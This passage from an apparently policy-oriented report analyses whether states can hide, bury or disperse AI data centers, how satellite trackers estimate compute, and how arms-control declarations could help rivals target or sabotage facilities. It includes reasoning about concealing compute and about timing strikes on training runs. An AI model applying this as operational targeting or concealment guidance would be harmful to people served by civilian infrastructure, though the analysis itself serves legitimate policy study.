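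A state considering a missile strike on data centers in China would also have to consider China's remaining ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is small but not zero by the estimates in CSIS's model. The Gulf states that Iran attacked had no nuclear weapons. Hidden missiles may therefore protect a nuclear-armed trailing power's data centers from physical attack better than secrecy about the data centers would. They protect much less against covert sabotage, which a rival can deny and which would rarely justify a nuclear war.

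## Judging whether AI computing power can be hidden, buried or dispersed

A state can hide, bury or disperse its data centers to help them survive an attack, but all three are harder to do with data centers than with missiles, mainly because of size. A mobile missile launcher is one large truck. The biggest AI data centers draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and Epoch AI measured one in Texas at about 3.5 square kilometers. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI power to air power, which also depends on fixed places that an enemy can target, such as airfields.

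### What gives a large site away

A large data center needs a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat that the site must remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse in a satellite image: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

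The researchers usually learn of a site before they look for it in overhead images. They follow company announcements, local news and social media, and they sometimes find one data center while studying another next door. In the United States, developers also need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the owner and the number of buildings.

Once analysts have found a site, they estimate its power from its cooling equipment. They count the units and fans, measure the fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server. An Nvidia H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power by about 1.74 to cover the other equipment. A site that could supply 100 megawatts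 to its computers could therefore run roughly 82,000 H100s.

Huawei's data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, shows how far this works without the owner's help. The table is based on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Date | What outsiders saw | Estimated compute in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing, after an official ceremony | 0 |
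| June 2025 | First building finished, cooling fans turning | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapor above the first building, a crane still over the next | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at the second building, cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at a third building | 81,000 |

Moving fans leave colored smears in satellite pictures because many satellite cameras record each color a moment apart. For a fourth building, the researchers relied on a local government notice that it had passed its completion check. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, reports that the cooling on the four buildings implied 286 megawatts. Separate estimates from the substation and the backup generators were similar, at 304 and 230 megawatts.

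The method has known errors. Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. It once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building after mistaking one type of cooler for another. Its chip counts are less certain than its power figures because the roof hides the chips. For Horinger, the researchers inferred the chips from Huawei's sales and a reported occupancy of about 76 percent of the racks. If the racks were full, the campus would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

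Chip purchases and construction work also leave traces. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page lists a database that uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where chips are, although smuggled chips don't appear in the customs records. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, a Romanian report relaying CNN, describes Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that plans nearly 90 data centers. Reporters there saw guards scanning the faces of arriving construction workers, traders selling them noodles and cigarettes outside the fence, and the names of Huawei and other companies on the façades.

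None of these companies seems to have been trying to hide. A government that wanted secrecy could leave off the company names, keep notices offline and put its own soldiers to work, but it would have more trouble disguising the construction. In Lebanon24's report on an Al Jazeera investigation, *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, satellite images show another Ulanqab campus going from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase of about 200 megawatts roughly 15 months later.

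### How much the trackers miss

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, up from about 15 percent in November 2025. The true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Growth in coverage has slowed as the easy-to-find sites run out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent across 86 sites in September, and 13 more sites added only two points. New chips arriving elsewhere during those months also slowed the growth by raising the world total.

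The gaps are largest in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells such data, describe a map of more than 1,000 Chinese data centers in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. These have over 24 gigawatts of capacity, though most of it may not be for AI. They also note that earlier published estimates of China's total differed by a factor of 15.

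Finding a data center is also easier than finding out what it is used for. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses a site, because AI developers rent computing from cloud providers under private contracts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the same problem with China: the American government cannot know how the chips are used without information on who the customers are.

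Governments have better satellites than these researchers do, as well as spies and intercepted messages. The United States therefore knows at least as much about China as public coverage shows, and probably much more.

### How large a secret project could be

Epoch AI warns that many data centers under 100 megawatts escape notice and that together they could hold a lot of compute, but it gives no probability that a site of a given size would go unnoticed. How much compute they could hold depends heavily on their chips. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2, the American site that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest, has about 1,180. A state that has to rely on Huawei's chips therefore has to hide about two and a half times as much power and heat for the same computing.

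| Hidden sites | Power for computers at each | H100-equivalents with Horinger's chips | H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 48,000 | 118,000 |
| 5 | 50 MW | 119,000 | 296,000 |
| 20 | 10 MW | 95,000 | 237,000 |

Five hidden sites of 50 megawatts each, using Huawei chips, would hold more computing power than Horinger does today, but only about 8 percent of what Colossus 2 holds. Matching Colossus 2 would take 31 sites of 100 megawatts each. A country trailing in AI could plausibly hide a project that would have been impressive a few years ago, but hiding one that keeps pace with the leader looks far harder.

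Such a project might not stand out in national electricity use. Epoch AI (2025) put 30 gigawatts at about 2.5 percent of China's average electricity load, so 250 megawatts would be about 0.02 percent. The same draw would be conspicuous on a small country's grid. A government could also avoid building a new substation by putting the chips in a factory that already has a heavy power connection, such as a steel mill. Many ordinary data centers would need upgrades before they could house the chips. Clancy and Naugle point out that the newest AI equipment needs liquid cooling and more electricity than older buildings may be able to deliver.

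Some AI chips may already be hidden. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by almost as many chips as Colossus 2 holds. Most of the smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centers whose owners have a business reason to keep quiet. Still, an outsider who cannot estimate the number of chips to within a million cannot rule out a secret project by adding up the known sites.

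Splitting a secret project into small sites makes each one harder to find but gives the searcher more chances. If d is the chance of finding each site, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding at least one of n sites is 1 − (1 − d)^n. Suppose a searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding one large site. If the project is split into five smaller sites, each with a 20 percent chance of being found, the searcher finds at least one 67 percent of the time. Splitting into five keeps the secret better only if each site's chance of being found is below about 13 percent.

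States with hidden missiles could take comfort in the same arithmetic, because if a searcher found one of five launchers, four were left to retaliate with. A state hiding compute from attack can reason the same way, since on average four of its five sites stay safe. But if it is hiding the existence of a project, perhaps one it has promised not to run, the discovery of a single site may be enough to expose it.

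### Building underground

Burying a data center can protect it even after a rival has found it, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is close to hopeless for a large project. They write that construction could take three to five times as long as for a standard data center, though they give no source or example for that figure. They also write that costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small installation, that the owner could hardly expand a finished cavern tenfold, and that rivals could sabotage construction.

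It is hard to test how quickly an AI data center could be built underground, because nobody is known to have put a frontier one there. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has operated a data center in hillside tunnels in Guizhou province since 2018, and a Norwegian company keeps servers in a disused mine and cools them with water from a fjord. These sites show that computers can run inside a mountain, but neither is a good guide to how long an underground AI data center would take to build. Tencent was housing the cloud servers of the time, which give off much less heat than AI racks, and the Norwegian company used a space that had already been dug.

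The estimate depends as much on the original build time as on the multiplier. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI follows take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. Multiplying the shortest time by three to five gives roughly three to five years, which is consistent with the "several additional years" that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. Multiplying the longest gives 11 to 18 years, long enough to make the project pointless.

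Even a two-year delay would be a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving field. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a cavern that matched today's record but opened two years late would have about a fifth of the record capacity by then. Its owner could install the newest chips just before opening, but the tunnels, cables and cooling would still limit how many.

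In Epoch AI's model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. If building underground multiplied only the $12 billion by five, the total would rise to $86 billion per gigawatt, or 2.3 times as much. A project of four or five gigawatts would then cost several hundred billion dollars, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. A site the size of Horinger would cost about $15 billion instead of $6.4 billion, which a large state could pay if it thought the protection was worth it.

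Small underground sites are therefore more realistic for a trailing power than the giant one that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. They would still need equipment at the surface to bring in power and remove heat, and an attack on that equipment could stop the computers without destroying them. Burying the chips might still be worthwhile for a state under export controls, because it can replace a transformer or a cooling tower more easily than 100,000 chips.

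### Training across distant sites

Dispersal is most useful to a state that cannot hide or bury a large site, but its success depends on how well separate sites can train one model together. During training, each group of chips processes its own batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their changes before starting the next step. Chips in one building do this over very fast cables, but sites hundreds of kilometers apart must use slower long-distance lines.

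Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers), and the change to each parameter takes two bytes. Each site then has to send the other two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, every time they combine their changes. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites wait for each exchange to finish, the slowdown depends on the speed of the line between them and how often they combine changes.

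| Capacity of the line | Time per exchange | Training time if they combine every step | Training time if they combine every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 17 times as long | 16% longer |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 2.6 times as long | 1.6% longer |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 16% longer | 0.2% longer |

Distance itself matters little, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five thousandths of a second. With many sites instead of two, each site would have to send up to about twice as much data per exchange.

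Researchers have worked for several years on training AI models across separate sites with less communication. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their results. In tests on small models spread over eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. But the copies drift apart while they train alone, and more of the work is wasted in combining them when there are more copies or they train alone for longer.

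Companies have trained AI models both across large data centers and on scattered machines. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers in 2023, and in late 2025 Microsoft linked its new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that they could work on the same model. These sites are huge and visible, and they have excellent connections. In late 2024, the American company Prime Intellect used the internet to train a model of 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, but the model was far smaller than the leading ones of the time.

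In 2025 Prime Intellect used scattered machines for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. In this kind of training, the model produces many answers, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which separate machines can do with little communication. A trailing power could therefore disperse this work, along with serving finished models to users, more easily than the initial training on text.

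The trailing power also has to combine more sites for the same result. Matching Colossus 2 would take 18 campuses with Horinger's current compute, and each extra site adds traffic and, with methods like DiLoCo, more drift. China's policy is moving toward concentration. According to BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, more than half of China's data-center projects are now in the north and northwest, where land and electricity are cheap. Beijing has designated eight national computing hubs and requires central approval before large projects can start. Eight hubs are safer than one, but 90 data centers in one city share the same roads, workers and weather, and to some extent the same grid.

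### Spare capacity and stored copies

A state that cannot prevent losses of computing capacity can build extra in advance. If it expects to lose a share f of its total and wants to carry on at full speed, it must add f/(1 − f) of the capacity it needs. To withstand the loss of three sites in ten, it needs 43 percent extra, which for a one-gigawatt requirement costs about $16 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The state can run ordinary services on the extra capacity and take them offline in an emergency.

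Empty buildings with power and cooling cost about a third as much as a complete site. They help if the chips survive and the original building does not, for example because the owner moved the chips out in a crisis. China has an advantage here because electricity and construction are not its bottleneck, but it would still need chips to train models in the spare buildings.

Keeping spare copies of the model weights is the cheapest protection. The trillion-parameter model in the example takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, though the extra data needed to resume an unfinished training run might make the total a few times larger. Each copy could also be stolen. Theft is a bigger worry for the leader than for the trailing power, at least while China's developers publish the weights of their best models anyway.

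### Observing progress

Deterrence through sabotage requires a state to know what its rival is achieving, which is harder than finding the rival's data centers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms, model designs and use of data may matter as much. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched much more expensive American systems in January 2025. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

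DeepSeek's construction plans have been less of a surprise than its R1 model. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg reports of a site of roughly one gigawatt that may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports rest on unnamed insiders, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. Still, the press was discussing the building more than a year before it could open, while the research behind R1 became widely known only when DeepSeek released the model.

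AI Frontiers describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI progress. It might miss a breakthrough, or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that the rival is racing to superintelligence. If progress came in sudden jumps, there would be little time to correct either mistake. The United States and China also face different problems in monitoring each other. American developers' lax security helps Chinese spies, who nevertheless have at least a dozen developers to watch. Chinese firms publish many of their models, but they operate in a closed society with fewer limits on counterintelligence. China might also understate its progress to avoid sabotage.

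A rival that searches and finds nothing may not be reassured. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other side has a secret project. If its search had a 60 percent chance of uncovering such a project, finding nothing should lower its estimate to about 4 percent. If the search had a 20 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. A trailing power that gets better at hiding therefore becomes less able to prove that it has no secret project, which may be a disadvantage if it has none.

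### The dispute over vulnerability

Strategists usually think survivable missiles stabilize a nuclear rivalry, because a state that knows it can retaliate has no need to fire early, and its rival gains little by attacking first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, works only if each side's AI projects stay open to sabotage. This is the reason for the proposed understandings against fortification, which are modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think even rumors of a fortified project could alarm a rival.

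The comparison with the 1972 treaty is better than it first seems. The treaty restricted missile defenses, which left cities exposed, but it allowed both sides to protect their means of retaliation by hardening silos and hiding submarines. Under MAIM, data centers are exposed as the cities were, and the hackers, spies and missiles that threaten them correspond to the protected weapons.

Data centers differ from Cold War cities as targets because an attacker may gain by striking them first. Destroying a city did little to reduce the enemy's ability to retaliate, so neither side had a reason to do it early. Destroying a data center may remove the danger the attacker fears, and the attacker may lose the chance by waiting. Mazarr similarly complains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being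 able to strike first.

Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers who had earlier criticised MAIM, proposes making AI systems hard to attack. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend and harden others, and build in spare capacity. It would also promise not to attack China's AI projects, ask China for the same promise, collect better intelligence and keep investing to avoid falling behind. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small, uneven steps, so that neither side would suddenly gain complete control. If that is right, neither side needs to rush to destroy the other's data centers.

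In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on what helped keep the Cold War stable. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes.

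Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's figures give this some support. The five largest sites it tracks, all American, account for about 28 percent of the power capacity in its database. Since the database covers just under half of the world's AI compute, those five sites hold something like an eighth of the total, or perhaps 18 percent of the American share. By the delay formula, a job that used the whole country's compute would take about a fifth longer if all five were lost. A company whose training run was at one of those sites would fare much worse.

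Mazarr proposes that the United States conceal its own AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, each side would have worse intelligence about the other, though that intelligence is supposed to keep them both calm. MAIM's supporters would say that this is why they prefer openness, but MAIM combines openness with the threat of attack, and a state has little reason to reveal its sites to a rival that reserves the right to destroy them.

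Both RAND proposals are written for the leading power, which benefits more from resilience than China does. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States could lose half its compute and still have eight times as much as China. China would want its own sites to be hard to hit and the largest American ones to stay exposed, because the threat to them is part of its leverage. A treaty against fortification would keep those American sites exposed, but it would also stop China from fortifying its own. Such a treaty would be hard to define, since companies build several sites, connect them and keep spare capacity for ordinary commercial reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss only fortification, but dispersal could weaken the threat of sabotage just as much.

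### Strikes on the wrong site

Hiding a project can put other sites in danger. Suppose a rival is sure that a secret project exists and has narrowed its location to ten equally likely data centers. To have a 90 percent chance of hitting it, the rival has to strike nine of them, at least eight of which run something else. The extra targets for hidden missiles were mostly empty silos, but the other data centers might process payrolls, hospital records and bank transfers, as the Gulf data centers that Iran struck did.

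Whether hiding computing power among many data centers protects a state depends on the kind of attack. Missile strikes on nine data centers in a nuclear-armed country would be a much bigger act of war than a strike on one, so a rival might well decide against them. Covert sabotage is easier to repeat. A rival that could get into the computers at all ten sites might interfere with every one, and the owner might never learn which faults were accidents.

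Hendrycks and colleagues cite this danger as a reason for the inspections they propose, which they say would lower "the risk of blanket sabotage". They compare the inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. AI Frontiers doubts that either government would distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones accurately and in time.

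Rivals are already less certain about how most large sites are used than about where they are. A rival can find Horinger in a satellite picture and estimate its power, but it cannot see what the chips are doing. If the owner keeps that secret, the rival has to guess about every large building it can see, including the harmless ones.

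## Measuring what a declaration adds to what a rival already knows

A rival can already find a campus like Horinger, so declaring its address would add almost nothing to what the rival knows, but the rival cannot see what the chips are doing, so declaring their use would add a great deal. An adviser judging a request to declare has to compare what the rival could do with and without the information. Political scientists have modeled this comparison for weapons, and most of the model carries over to AI.

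### One state may arm while the other watches

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limit weapons when a limit would save both sides money. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it. But inspection may also show the other side how to attack it more effectively. They named this problem the transparency-security trade-off.

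In the model, two states bargain over something both want, one period after another. The arming state can secretly try to build a new weapon. The monitor watches for this and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own, limited strikes or war. In each period the arming state decides whether to be open to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors, or closed, and then whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, the monitor notices at once and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, the monitor may find out, and is more likely to if the arming state is open.

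For AI, "arming" could mean secretly training a model above an agreed limit, and the monitor could respond with the kind of sabotage described in MAIM.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and tries to arm, and the monitor may respond with an arms race or war. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that the state stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the monitor expects anyway. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating, though American officials treated Iraq's refusals as evidence of it before 2003.

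### When a deal works without inspections

The condition for a deal depends on the quantities in the table, whose values are invented for illustration. The thing in dispute is worth 1 per period, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Present worth of 1 unit received next period | 0.9 |
| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
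| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt | 0.3 if closed, 0.7 if open |
| W | What the arming state would get from a conflict once newly armed | 7 |
| P | What the arming state gets if the deal collapses | 3 |
| M | What the monitor gets if the deal collapses | 6.5 |
| S | What the two save by keeping the deal, or 10 − M − P | 0.5 |

A deal without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

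The right side is the arming state's temptation, the expected gain from one secret attempt minus the attempt's cost. The left side is what the attempt puts at risk. The monitor can offer the arming state up to S as a reward for good behavior, and withdraws it if the attempt succeeds and becomes visible (chance λ) or fails but the monitor detects it (chance τ(1 − λ)).

With the closed value of τ, the left side is 0.9 × 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.17, and the right side is 0.26. Cheating is worthwhile, so the monitor will not make the deal. It would need at least a 53 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

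An arms agreement needs more monitoring when arming is quicker or matters more. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one extra weapon makes less difference under a limit. Likewise, a generous limit on the size of AI training runs would need less monitoring than a prohibition. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers provided enough monitoring.

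### How inspections can make a deal or ruin it

Suppose the arming state opens up and τ rises to 0.7. If the inspectors learn only whether it is complying, the left side of the condition becomes 0.33, which exceeds 0.26, and the deal holds. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that when openness has no effect on how a conflict would go, some level of imperfect monitoring will always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

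When openness does help the monitor fight, the deal must also pass what they call the security requirement. Let Mₒ be what the monitor could get from a conflict using what it has learned. Let E be what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming, which is δ[λW + (1 − λ)P] − k, or 2.96 here. A deal needs

δMₒ + E ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

The right side, 9 in the example, is the total the two states can divide between them from the next period on. If their temptations to walk away add up to more than that, no division can keep both in the deal.

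| Situation | Chance of detection | Monitor's value from conflict | Arming state's value from conflict | Risk against temptation | Sum of temptations (limit 9) | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 30% | 6.5 | 3 | 0.17 against 0.26 | not needed | No, cheating pays |
| Open, inspectors learn only about compliance | 70% | 6.5 | 3 | 0.33 against 0.26 | 8.81 | Yes |
| Open, inspectors learn a little more | 70% | 6.6 | 2.95 | 0.30 against 0.26 | 8.90 | Yes |
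| Open, inspectors learn a lot more | 70% | 6.8 | 2.75 | 0.30 against 0.28 | 9.08 | No, attacking pays |

In the last two rows S falls to 0.45, because a monitor that catches the arming state cheating would now attack while that state was still exposed. The final row is the dangerous one because the monitor would rather use what it has learned than keep its promise, even though monitoring there is good enough to deter cheating.

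The monitor's value from conflict can rise only from 6.5 to about 6.7 before the deal fails. The margin is narrow because conflict in this example destroys only 0.5 of the 10 units, so the monitor was already close to indifferent between the deal and conflict. A monitor that expects nuclear retaliation places a much lower value on conflict, so it would have to learn far more before an attack became attractive. A trailing power with survivable missiles can therefore safely disclose more about its data centers than one without them.

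Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that the monitor never suspects an attempt that did not happen, but a busy commercial cluster could easily look like a forbidden training run. The second is that both sides know every number in the table, but real governments have to guess most of them.

Governments also disagree about how much detection is enough. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

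### When looking costs little

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mild when inspectors can check a limit at a few large places that hold no other secrets. They compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Production is slow and happens at a few big plants, while weapon-making is quick, small in scale and possible at many military bases, so checking for it would expose much more. A civilian company in a country with a free press also has less to lose from an inspection than an army in a closed state.

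*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that the method of monitoring also matters. A state that can verify a limit with its own satellites gets no new military advantage from an agreement, because it was already taking the pictures. Methods that need the other side's consent are riskier, and the risk depends on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the ability to prove to the inspected state what the monitor did and did not collect. A fixed camera has a known resolution and line of sight, but a human inspector can look at something else, and nobody can check afterwards what the inspector remembers.

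Vaynman expects artificial intelligence to make this worse. A state used to have a fair idea of which details it had to hide. Once a rival can use software to combine many sources, a detail that looks harmless may reveal a secret when added to the others, and the state can't tell which detail will. The rival could try to reassure the state by showing how the software works, but that would give away some of the rival's own secrets.

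Compute falls between the easy and the hard cases. Daley draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays put and looks like nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. The two factors that matter are how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy. A cluster of AI chips is large and fixed like a silo, but its uses are as hard to tell apart as a fermenter's, and the same machines may serve a chatbot, a laboratory and an intelligence agency.

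So a declaration about AI can cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on which fact the state declares.

| What the state declares | What a rival can learn without it | What is new | Main use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Most large campuses | Small or disguised sites, and whether the list is complete | Finding the last targets |
| Total stock | A wide range, based on trade, production and power | A single figure | Working out how much it has not found |
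| Use | Little beyond the finished models | Which site matters, and when | Choosing the target and the moment |

### Locations

Vaynman gives both sides of the argument about declaring the locations of military bases. If an agreement requires a state to list its bases, the list also tells a rival what to target, however well the inspections are designed. But declaring a base creates no new weakness if satellite pictures already show it.

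A declaration of China's biggest AI campuses would mostly repeat what a rival already knows, since even private researchers can track them. A list would add new information mainly about small sites, chips installed in existing factories, and buildings whose owners have reasons to stay quiet.

Those last addresses help an attacker most, because the delay grows fastest as the attacker gets close to destroying all of a state's compute. A training job takes ten times as long after an attack destroys 90 percent of the compute, and twenty times as long after one destroys 95 percent. A state that has hidden a tenth of its compute therefore risks more by declaring that tenth than by declaring the rest.

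A list also saves the rival work. Vaynman notes that during the Cold War, when there were few satellites, a declaration could free satellites to look for something else. Satellites are now cheap and plentiful, so the saving is smaller, but analysts who don't have to confirm the known sites can still spend that time on the unknown ones.

### Total stock and the complete list

A declared total of AI chips, like a declared number of missiles, can help an attacker even if it gives no locations. The attacker subtracts the chips at the sites it has found, and the remainder is what it has missed.

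Suppose a rival knows of sites that hold 70 units of compute and can destroy them all. It thinks attacking is worthwhile only if doing so removes at least 80 percent of the state's total, which would make a training job take at least five times as long. It does not know the total but considers 70, 100 and 140 units equally likely. An attack would remove everything in the first case, 70 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third, so the rival sees a one-in-three chance that attacking is worthwhile.

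| What the state declares, if the rival believes it | Share the rival can destroy | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100%, 70% or 50% | One chance in three |
| A total of 80 | 88% | Yes |
| A total of 100 | 70% | No |
| A total of 100, and the address of a site with 10 units | 80% | Yes |
| A total of 140 | 50% | No |
| A total of 140, and every address | 100%, if it has enough weapons | Yes |

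The dividing line is a total of 87.5, since 70 is 80 percent of that. A believable figure below the line invites an attack because the rival learns that its list is nearly complete, even though it learns no new address. A believable figure above the line protects the state for as long as the missing sites stay hidden.

The effect of a declaration also depends on whether the rival would have attacked without it. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the rival and a failed one is worth −1. With a one-in-three chance of success, the rival expects to lose a third of a unit and doesn't attack. A state with a total of 80 would then be safe if it kept quiet and in danger if it declared. If success is instead worth 3, the rival expects to gain a third of a unit and attacks, so a state with a total of 140 would be in danger if it kept quiet and safe if it declared.

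The uncertainty in this example is realistic. Even if every other part of the estimate is exact, Epoch AI's range for the chips smuggled into China implies that the country's total could be from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. If China honestly declared its total, whether that would expose the country depends on how much of its compute the United States has already located, which Beijing does not know.

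The Admiralty faced a similar choice in 1932, when Britain was resisting inspections at the disarmament talks. Coe and Vaynman quote its warning that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that whether this was tolerable was "entirely dependent upon the facts remaining unknown to other countries". The British also worried that if France learned how little Britain had, it might stop trusting the British promise to defend it against Germany. A trailing AI power that declared a small stock could lose the confidence of allies and foreign customers in the same way.

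A high declared figure deters attack only as far as the rival believes it. A state with 70 units would like its rival to think it has 140, and the rival knows this. If the rival gives a claim of 140 only a 50 percent chance of being sincere and otherwise keeps its old estimate, the chance it assigns to an attack being worthwhile falls from one in three to one in six. Removing the remaining doubt would mean showing the rival the hidden sites, which turns them into targets. A claim of 80 is easier to believe from a state that fears attack, because it has no reason to invent a figure that puts it in danger. Under an agreement that caps compute, a low figure is the suspicious one, because states have a reason to understate what they hold.

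A rival can also learn from a state's silence. If states could prove their totals without revealing any locations, one with 140 units would do so and be safe. The rival could then assume that a silent state had 70 or 100, which raises the chance that an attack would be worthwhile from one in three to one in two. A state with 100 units would now want to declare as well, leaving only the state with 70 with a reason to stay silent, so the rival could infer its total. Secrecy protects the most exposed state only while better-protected states are also secretive, whether from habit or because they cannot prove what they hold.

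### Use

A declaration of use would do the most to show compliance but would also reveal the most. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories and for data on how the chips are connected, how busy they are, the traffic between them and the training job itself.

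The monitor could also learn from these records how fast the other state can assemble compute in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its research. Even reports stating only that each run was within the limit could show how often the laboratory runs experiments. Outage records could show how reliable the country's computing is. The monitor can store the records and reanalyze them years later with better software, so the state has to guess what future tools could extract from them.

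A schedule of training runs is more directly useful to an attacker. If the state keeps copies of its half-trained models, an attack at the start of a run causes twice the delay of one halfway through, so an attacker that knew the start date could cause more delay without hitting more targets. Daley's agreement requires advance notice of runs, which would reveal that date.

Openness about how data centers are used can also protect a state whose rival might otherwise strike many of them to be sure of hitting one secret project. Reliable evidence that the others do ordinary work would remove the reason to strike them, but it would also expose any secret site they had helped to hide. A state therefore gains from declaring its uses if it has no secret project and the rival can check the declaration.

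Daley expects each demand for access to lead to further demands. A state that fears spying restricts its records, which leaves its rival in doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite this doubt to call for a stricter standard. That standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Better analytical software speeds up this cycle because it makes both violations and unrelated secrets easier to detect. Daley thinks engineers need to separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, but admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

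He also doubts that a leading state would accept such monitoring if it expected a short lead to become permanent, since early warning would help its rival catch up. A state that trails in AI might welcome the monitoring. It may thus have more to lose from its own disclosures but also more to gain from the leader's.

### Chips that report where they are

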